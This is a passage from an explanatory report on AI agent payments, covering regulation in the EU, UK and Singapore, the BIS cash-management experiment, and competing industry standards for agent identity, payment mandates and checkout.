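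- **The owners control both wallets themselves.** No wallet firm is there to identify anyone. Sanctions law still binds both owners, but neither may know who the other is.

In the third case, a facilitator could check both addresses against sanctions lists before submitting the transfer. This would catch known addresses but not one that a sanctioned person had just created. The stablecoin's issuer can often freeze coins, and the US GENIUS Act of 2025 requires issuers to be able to do so when they receive a lawful order. But issuers usually freeze coins after the payment, and a seller can move the $0.40 within seconds.

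The new EU regulation would also exempt stablecoin payments from *verification of payee*, in which a bank compares the recipient's name with the account number. The Council's text cites the cost of the system and the small number of such payments. The exemption makes sense for now, but agents may make these payments common.

Under the draft, a bank that suspects fraud should contact the payer before it refuses an ordinary transfer. If she is asleep, her agent may be the only one available to answer, and the fraudster may have hijacked the agent. The bank should therefore not treat the agent's answer as hers. For instant euro transfers, the bank has only ten seconds and doesn't have to contact her. UK firms can delay some suspicious payments for up to 72 hours, which gives the payer time to wake up and check.

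### What the authorities have published

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and covers agents in general, not just payments. Under it, organizations should limit an agent's access and autonomy in advance, keep named people accountable, build in technical controls, and tell users which responsibilities remain theirs. GLEIF quotes the framework's statement that existing principles "need to be translated in practice for Agents". The framework doesn't settle whether a €100 ceiling counts as consent to a €92 payment.

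UK authorities have come closest to asking that question directly. In March 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments", as Payment Expert (2026) reports. The Treasury's July consultation then asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments need updating. It closed on 6 October, according to the law firm Linklaters. The Treasury has also committed to revoking the current regulations on strong customer authentication so that the FCA can write rules based on outcomes.

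A review led by Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, could widen the FCA's role. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects it to prompt scrutiny of which firms the FCA regulates, which matters greatly to agent providers. Mills expects people to delegate more and more to AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings the FCA together with the UK's competition, communications and data protection regulators, asked firms in autumn 2025 where existing rules hold back agentic AI.

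The EU has moved more slowly on agents while rewriting payment law as a whole. The Council adopted its position on the new regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, but Parliament still has to vote (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). In November 2025, the EBA found no significant contradictions between the EU's AI Act and payment law and no immediate need for new guidelines, according to Regulation Tomorrow. This finding doesn't settle much for agents, because two laws can be consistent and still both fail to cover a case.

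| Authority | Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's IMDA | Framework for agentic AI, January 2026 | Voluntary guidance |
| FCA | Payments priorities report, March 2026 | Statement of plans, not a rule |
| UK Treasury | Payment services reform, July 2026 | Closed consultation |
| UK Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | Call for views on agentic AI, autumn 2025 | Closed consultation |
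| EU Council and Parliament | Payment Services Regulation | Draft law |
| EBA | Opinion on stablecoin services, February 2026 | Guidance to national authorities |
| EBA | Factsheet on the AI Act, November 2025 | Information, not a rule |
| Reserve Bank of India | Rules on authentication and recurring payments | Binding, but not written for agents |
| FinCEN | Guidance on virtual currencies, 2019 | Guidance on binding rules, not written for agents |
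| Bank for International Settlements (BIS) | Paper on AI cash management, November 2025 | Research |

### The BIS cash-management experiment

The BIS paper *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, by Iñaki Aldasoro and Ajit Desai, was an early test of whether a general-purpose model could do part of a bank treasurer's job. Aldasoro and Desai gave ChatGPT's reasoning model written scenarios from a wholesale payment system, where banks send each other large sums during the day.

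The difficulty is deciding when to send each payment. Suppose a bank has $10 million available and two $1 million payments waiting, but may soon have to make an urgent $10 million payment. Sending the small payments now avoids delay but leaves too little for the urgent one. Aldasoro and Desai tested the model in scenarios that included sudden cash shortages and payments with competing priorities. They looked at whether it kept a reserve, put urgent payments first and balanced speed against the cash it used.

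Aldasoro and Desai found that an AI model with no special training in cash management made recommendations that closely matched careful human practice. They concluded that agents could take over much of the routine work, though authorities might need to add safeguards.

The experiment was a simulation in which the model only gave advice, so no money moved. Nobody tried to mislead the model, and it didn't have to prove that it had authority to pay. Today's models are much more capable, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The experiment showed fairly early that good judgment about payments was within reach, but it didn't test the controls a bank would need before letting an agent act on that judgment.

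### New rules, guidance or supervised trials

Academic lawyers have proposed broader guardrails. They want clear liability rules, perhaps including strict liability and compulsory insurance for providers or developers. They also want anti-money-laundering standards written for agents, detailed logs of agents' decisions, stronger data protection, and a right for consumers to demand human intervention. To support these measures, they propose a public register of certified agents, common technical standards, international cooperation, and a mandatory "kill switch" that stops an agent immediately.

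Some controls that could apply to agent payments have already worked in share trading. EU law requires firms that trade shares by algorithm to check orders against limits before sending them, keep detailed records, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. It does not prescribe how the algorithms make decisions. Payment limits and a kill switch could work in much the same way, provided the switch cuts off the agent's access to money.

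A register of certified agents is less convincing, since it would need revising with every model update and could shut out small developers. Europe had a similar problem with open banking, where detailed technical standards let many banks block screen scraping once regulators had approved their official interfaces. Financial technology firms complained that some of those interfaces were incomplete or unreliable.

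Regulators could answer several of these questions through guidance, which is faster than legislation. For example, they could explain when a checkout agent needs a license or whether a facilitator is an intermediary. Guidance can't remove a binding requirement such as dynamic linking, but the EBA's treatment of stablecoin firms shows that authorities can agree not to prioritize enforcement for a limited time. They could do the same for small agent payments.

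Supervised trials can give regulators the evidence they need to write both rules and guidance. NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were working with the FCA in late 2025 as they prepared to test agentic AI with retail customers, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The FCA also runs a "Supercharged Sandbox" where firms can experiment with AI, and the Treasury reports record demand for its second round. A trial needs to be fairly large to be useful, because ruling out an error rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 purchases without a mistake. Even then, the result may not apply to customers who are less careful than the volunteers.

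For authentication, a narrow change to the law looks better than waiting or starting over. Regulators could let a customer authenticate a maximum amount, a list of payees and an end date, as long as her bank enforces all three and keeps a running total. The maximum could start at perhaps €100 and rise if trials go well. Customers who want their agent to buy from any shop would still have to approve the final purchase or rely on an exemption.

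Private rules for agent payments are arriving before regulators' rules. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), Visa and Mastercard have issued rules or guidance meant to slow adoption and make users define clearly what they delegate. These apply through the networks' contracts, so they don't protect someone whose agent pays by bank transfer or stablecoin.

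## Who writes the standards and whether they fit together

A card network can set rules for its own members, but a shopper's agent, wallet and bank, and the shop itself, may all use software from different companies. Several industry bodies are working on the parts these systems need to share. By early December 2026, none of the main bodies appeared to have finished a standard for agent payments. Visa and Mastercard take part in most of this work.

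### The FIDO Alliance's two groups

The FIDO Alliance is best known for passkeys, which let people log in with a fingerprint or a phone instead of a password. On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced work on agents in two groups:

- **Agentic Authentication** works on how a person can let an agent sign in and act for her without giving it her password. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired it at launch, with vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and the identity software company Okta.
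- **Payments** writes specifications for purchases by agents. Its chairs come from Mastercard and Visa.

The Payments group started with two contributions, Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. FIDO said it would review and develop both, so a company that builds on AP2 version 0.2 today may have to change its software later. Google has given up ownership of AP2 but keeps a good deal of influence over it. It described the transfer as a way to keep AP2 "platform-agnostic and community-led". In practice the community is FIDO's membership, because FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* tells everyone else to look into joining.

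Neither group appears to have published a draft yet. Seven months isn't long for a standards body, but Visa and Mastercard were processing live agent payments before the groups existed.

Kaushik, FIDO's technology chief, expects protocols to diverge in how they represent consent and limits unless someone coordinates them. Such differences are easy to miss. Suppose two protocols each have a field for a maximum amount, but only one counts delivery towards it. Their software could exchange messages without error, yet with a $100 limit, one system would allow a $95 pair of shoes with $8 delivery and the other would reject it.

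FIDO's plans also include little about stablecoins. Forkast counts Coinbase and its x402 protocol as part of FIDO's coalition, but the only contributions FIDO announced in April came from Google and Mastercard.

### EMVCo and its six owners

American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa own EMVCo. According to EMVCo, each has two representatives on the Board of Managers, so the card networks hold all twelve seats.

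EMVCo's ownership has widened since Europay, Mastercard and Visa founded it in February 1999. Europay merged with Mastercard three years later. Japan's JCB bought a one-third stake in 2004, and American Express later bought a quarter, according to Finextra's *American Express acquires EMVCo stake*. UnionPay and Discover joined in 2013.

Other companies can take part without owning a share. EMVCo's *Engaging the Industry* (2024) reports 78 Associates and 380 Subscribers. Advisors, who include card issuers and merchants' banks, can propose new work and vote on final drafts of new specifications. Participants also see some drafts early. In mid-2026, EMVCo offered draft updates to 3-D Secure and its payment token specification only to Associates and Subscribers (EMVCo, 2026). EMVCo may adapt both technologies for agents, so a small shop that wants to prepare has to join or wait for the final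 versions.

EMVCo has published two relevant drafts this year. The June draft covers a digital credential for card payments. EMVCo (2026) intends this credential to support the dynamic linking that European rules require. The September draft proposes Intent Services, a shared record of what a consumer has allowed. EMVCo says it is working with FIDO, the OpenID Foundation, the OpenWallet Foundation and W3C.

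It would make sense for FIDO to define the signed permission and for EMVCo to track its status and make it available to the card issuer. This works only if both use the same fields with the same meanings.

### Other bodies with relevant work

| Body | How it works | Relevant work | What that work leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Anyone can join a working group, which decides by rough consensus | Web Bot Auth for signed requests; formats for signed credentials | Whether the user agreed to a purchase |
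| W3C | Member organizations lead the work, and the public can comment | A data model for verifiable credentials; a payment interface for browsers | Limits on what an agent may buy later |
| OpenID Foundation | Members and other contributors work in groups | OpenID Connect; methods for presenting credentials; *Identity Management for Agentic AI* | Who pays for an agent's mistake |
| Linux Foundation | It hosts projects that have their own technical leadership | Agent2Agent, for messages between agents; Model Context Protocol (MCP), for connecting models to tools | A common payment permission |
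| x402 Foundation | Coinbase and Cloudflare announced it in 2025 | x402 payments for web requests | Refunds and proof of delivery |
| NIST | A US government agency that consults the public | An initiative on agent standards and a consultation on agent identity, both from early 2026 | Private firms can usually ignore its guidance |

Anyone can submit an IETF draft, so a draft isn't necessarily the IETF's own work. A company that advertises support for "an IETF draft" may be using something that only one person has endorsed. *AAuth-Protocol* (IETF, 2026), for example, is an individual proposal with four ways for an agent to get access to a service. In the simplest, the agent only proves its identity, and the most complex involves four parties. In *Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol (DAAP)*, Kumar (2026) proposes a cryptographic identity for each agent and a procedure for getting a person's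 consent, which would cover payments too. Kumar's February draft was due to expire on 31 August 2026.

### Two attempts to connect the systems

In September, Ant International, the Singapore company behind the Alipay+ wallet network, began working with Visa and Mastercard on a shared way to recognize agents. The three companies are building on Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and Ant's Agentic Mobile Protocol.

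Suppose Visa has approved a shopping agent, and a customer wants it to pay from a wallet on Ant's network. Today the agent provider might have to register again with Ant. A shared framework could let Ant rely on some of Visa's checks, which should save the provider some paperwork. But each company will keep its own approval and risk procedures, according to The Straits Times, so Ant could still refuse the agent or the payment.

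On 19 November, Mastercard and Ant announced progress in verifying agents' identity and authority to pay. Thailand Business News' *Mastercard and Ant International Advance Trusted Agentic Commerce in Asia Pacific* (2026) describes milestones in everyday purchases and business payments. The article is the companies' own press release, so it isn't strong evidence of how well the systems work together.

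Meta and the AI company Sierra are trying to standardize an earlier step, in which an agent signs in to a business. They announced the Personal Agent Protocol, also called Poppy, on 6 October with Walmart, Shopify, Stripe and others. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, reports that it uses OAuth, an established method for giving software access to an account without sharing the password. For a shoe order, it might work like this:

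1. The agent reads a file on the shop's website to find out how to connect.
2. It starts as a guest and asks whether a size 38 is in stock.
3. If it needs the customer's account, she signs in and chooses read-only or write access.
4. The shop decides whether the agent continues through its website, through a direct software interface or by talking to the shop's own agent.

Draft 0.1 of the Personal Agent Protocol came out on 9 October under an open license, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) from poppy.md, an independent tracker. The draft doesn't cover payments or more detailed permissions. Write access might let an agent change an order, but it doesn't set a spending limit of, say, $100, so the customer would still need a mandate or a restricted payment token.

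On the same day, Sierra announced 35 more design partners, including OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard. Anthropic, Google and Amazon were not on the partner lists. The tracker rates the overlap as high with both Visa's protocol and PACT, a protocol from the AI companies Decagon and Instinct, which are also involved in Poppy. Dina points out that Stripe and Shopify had already joined Visa's protocol. Partner lists are weak evidence of what anyone will use, because a company that doesn't know which protocol will win can protect itself with little effort by joining all of them.

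### Where the specifications overlap

The table groups the main specifications by function. It includes the startup Skyfire's Know Your Agent protocol, which, according to Consumer Reports, attaches identity credentials to ordinary web requests.

| Function | Main specifications | How they fit together | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the agent | Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard's Agent Pay, Skyfire's protocol | They duplicate each other, though Visa and Mastercard share a signing method | A list of agents that every shop accepts |
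| Signing in to a business | Poppy, PACT | Duplicates | Limits on price and quantity |
| Recording permission | AP2, Verifiable Intent | Large overlap, but the same FIDO group now handles both | Delegation to a second agent, and a common way to withdraw permission |
| Tracking permission | Intent Services | Complements AP2 and Verifiable Intent | Budgets that also cover bank transfers and stablecoins |
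| Checkout | ACP, UCP | Duplicates | One procedure for calling the shopper back |
| Settlement | Card tokens, x402, MPP | Cards and stablecoins complement each other; x402 and MPP overlap | A common method for bank transfers |
| Delivery and refunds | Agentic Settlement Protocol, TessPay | Competing designs for escrow | Cheap proof of what a parcel contains |
| Disputes | Card network rules, Legal Context Protocol | Complements: the networks have a procedure, and the protocol records the seller's terms | A category for an agent's mistake, and a standard way to request a mandate |

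The duplication is worst in identification and checkout, where a company can gain customers or control access to them. Far fewer companies are working on refunds and disputes, probably because a better refund standard would mostly cost sellers and agent providers money.

### Can a shop check a mandate from another protocol?

Suppose a shopper's agent uses AP2, and she has signed open mandates for one pair of running shoes for at most $100. Whether a shop can check her permission depends on what its software supports:

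| The shop supports | What it can do with her permission |
|---|---|
| UCP with the AP2 extension | Check the Checkout Mandate |
| UCP alone | Ask her to approve the final order on a trusted screen |
| ACP | Take the order and a restricted token, but ACP's basic checkout calls have no step for testing an AP2 mandate |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol alone | Confirm which registered agent sent the request, but not what she allowed |
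| Verifiable Intent | Probably decode the data, but perhaps reject the permission |
| Poppy alone | See that she granted write access, but not her limits |

AP2 and Verifiable Intent should be the easiest pair to connect because their designs are similar. But Verifiable Intent has stricter rules about who signs and is designed for longer-lasting permissions. Even if neither difference matters for a particular purchase, the shop's software still has to recognize the fields and trust whoever vouches for the key.

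A translation service wouldn't fully solve this, and a shared format would be better. Rewriting the mandate in another format changes the text, which breaks the shopper's signature. The service would have to sign the new version itself, and the shop would then be trusting the service instead of checking her signature. Sending the original too would preserve the evidence for a dispute, but it would help the shop only if its software could read the original.

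No company appears to have publicly demonstrated a full check of a mandate across two different protocols.

The purchase might still succeed. If her wallet supports AP2, it can check the $100 limit and release a card token that works at an ordinary checkout. But the shop has no mandate to compare with the basket, so it can't check whether the agent ordered the right goods, such as a size 38 rather than a 39.

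### What chip cards needed besides a specification

Chip cards are the most useful precedent because they show what it takes for thousands of banks and millions of shops to adopt a payment standard. A magnetic stripe gives every terminal the same data, which a thief can copy onto a blank card. A chip creates a new code for each purchase, so copied data is much less useful.

Europay, Mastercard and Visa published the first widely used specifications for chip cards, known as EMV, in 1996. By the end of 2025 there were more than 15.6 billion chip cards, and more than 97% of in-person card transactions used the technology, according to EMVCo.

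The specifications needed certification to be useful. *EMVCo*, from the Dutch payments association Betaalvereniging, describes certification programs for suppliers of cards, terminals and online payment products, in which specialized organizations test the products. A bank in one country can therefore expect its cards to work in terminals it has never tested.

EMVCo doesn't decide who pays for fraud, so the card networks then used their own rules to give companies a financial reason to upgrade. Before October 2015, US card issuers generally bore the loss when a thief used a counterfeit card in a shop. Afterward, the loss usually fell on whichever side hadn't upgraded. If a thief copied the stripe of a chip card and used the copy at a shop that could only read stripes, the shop's bank had to pay and normally passed the cost on to the shop. If the card had no chip but the shop had a working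 chip terminal, the issuer paid.

During the US change, many merchants bought chip terminals but had to wait for certification before they could switch them on, and in the meantime they paid for the fraud. Merchants sued, and in 2025 Visa and Mastercard agreed to pay about $200 million to settle. A network that plans a similar change for agents should first make sure small merchants can get their software tested in time.

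The comparison with agents fails in several ways. A terminal either reads chips or it doesn't, so it was usually clear who had failed to upgrade. It is harder to tell who is at fault when an agent stays within its limits but picks a worse pair of shoes. Hardware also changes slowly. EMVCo is already working to ensure that terminal software approved before 2031 can process payments after 2038, while an agent provider may replace its language model several times a year.

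After payment cards gained chips, much card fraud moved online, where a chip couldn't help. Similarly, if card networks introduce strict checks for agents, attackers may move to stablecoins or to shops that don't use the checks.

3-D Secure is a closer precedent. When an issuer successfully authenticates an online shopper, network rules usually make the issuer, rather than the shop, liable for later fraud claims. A network could offer similar protection to shops that check a mandate. If the signature, basket and limits all matched, the shop wouldn't pay for a later claim that the purchase was unauthorized. This would give shops a good reason to support mandates. It wouldn't settle who pays when the agent had permission but chose badly, which needs a separate rule for agent providers.

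### What tests exist

EMVCo lists approval programs for cards and phones, payment terminals and 3-D Secure, but none for agent payments. FIDO also certifies products but doesn't seem to have announced a program for payment agents.

The available tests belong to individual companies or protocols. Mastercard tests the software of merchants in Agent Pay, and Visa runs a test program in Europe. UCP's developers publish conformance tests, and OpenAI checked merchants that wanted to join Instant Checkout. Passing one test doesn't count toward another, and none shows that a shop can check a permission from a different protocol.

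PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) argues that standards become useful when broad aims turn into defined requirements, common tests and evidence. The first common test for mandates could be fairly simple. A tester would give the same 200 mandates and baskets to software from several companies and compare the answers. Every program should reject a $101 basket under a $100 limit and an order that arrives after the permission has expired. If the programs disagree, either one has a bug or the specification is ambiguous.

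Such a test would quickly have exposed the AP2 sample that puts 100.50 in a field for whole cents. It would also have to name exact versions, because AP2 changed so much between versions 0.1 and 0.2 that "supports AP2" is too vague. EMVCo already names exact versions when it requires version 4.4d of its test plan for some terminal software.

### One framework or several competing protocols

The usual argument for a common framework is that it lowers costs. Companies would have to build 10 × 50 = 500 connections to link ten agent platforms separately to each of fifty payment providers, but only 10 + 50 = 60 if everyone connected to one standard.

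The real saving would be smaller, because companies such as Stripe and Shopify already support several protocols for merchants. A small shop may never need to know which one an agent uses. But the shop then depends on its platform for access to agents, which makes changing platforms harder.

PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) suggests that merchants' biggest mistake could be waiting for one protocol to win, because there probably won't be a single winner. That seems right for checkout. If the industry had standardized on Instant Checkout in 2025, it would have adopted a design that OpenAI scaled back six months later. UCP's link back to the shop's own page also came from a competing protocol. And a flaw in a single shared design would affect the whole industry.

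Competition is much less useful for the record of what the user allowed. A shopper gains nothing from having her $100 limit recorded in five different formats, and she may lose evidence of it when she changes agents or shops. The best arrangement is probably a small shared standard for recording permissions, their withdrawal and disputes, with competition in checkout and agents.

Open specifications don't prevent lock-in, because an open license lets anyone copy Poppy's draft but doesn't give them a vote on the next version. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, expects the money to go to whoever runs discovery, sets the default permissions and sees the sessions. Most customers will accept the defaults, so the company that writes them has a lot of power. A company that sees sessions at many businesses can also learn things about demand that no single shop can. Neely advises executives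 to ask whether an uncertified agent, or one that uses another payment rail, could still reach their businesses.

Card networks have similar incentives. According to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026), Visa and Mastercard are competing to own the rules for authentication and authorization in business payments, as well as to process more transactions. Both own part of EMVCo, supply the chairs of FIDO's Payments group and take part in Poppy and the project with Ant. Their experience is valuable, and a card standard would be useless without them, but letting them decide alone which agents may pay, or whether a cheaper payment rail gets equal treatment, would be unwise.

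### Who gets a say

When FIDO announced its work on agents, it published supporting statements from twelve companies on its board, including Google, four payment companies, three password managers and several identity and security firms. None of the twelve is a consumer group, bank or shop. Among large retailers, CVS Health has a role in the authentication group and Walmart is involved in Poppy, but small shops have no obvious representative except their software suppliers.

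Consumer Reports has pushed for a broader debate and, with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, brought Stripe, Visa and Skyfire together to publicly discuss the early protocols. Its product research director, Ginny Fahs, wants agents to reflect what shoppers care about, including affordability, sustainability and the treatment of workers. These are hard to standardize, and shoppers disagree about them. A more modest first step would be to give consumer groups a vote on what an approval screen must show and how long agent providers must keep records.

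The geographic balance is also poor. Four of EMVCo's six owners are American, one is Japanese and one is Chinese. People in India and Brazil make huge numbers of instant payments through UPI and Pix, and many Kenyans pay by mobile money, but the operators of those systems own no part of EMVCo. EMVCo's drafts for agents also cover only cards. The project with Ant should help wallet users in Asia, but it leaves out many other local systems.

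Public bodies could represent these people better but work more slowly. EMVCo published a draft framework for agent payments about ten months after announcing its work on them, whereas the European Parliament still has to vote on the new payment regulation that the Commission proposed in 2023.

Payment and consumer law already apply to agents but leave many practical questions open, so Forkast exaggerates when it describes FIDO as stepping into a "regulatory vacuum". Industry groups are well placed to write message formats and tests, but they are a poor choice to decide which losses consumers bear, because most of their members would prefer that someone else pay.

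Singapore offers a possible compromise. Ant, Visa and Mastercard are working through BuildFin.ai, a platform convened by the country's central bank that includes financial institutions, technology companies and researchers. A public authority that convenes such a platform could ask for consumer representatives, free access to drafts and fair terms for small agent providers. If Visa or Mastercard refuses to list an agent, its provider should at least be told why and be able to appeal to someone outside the network.
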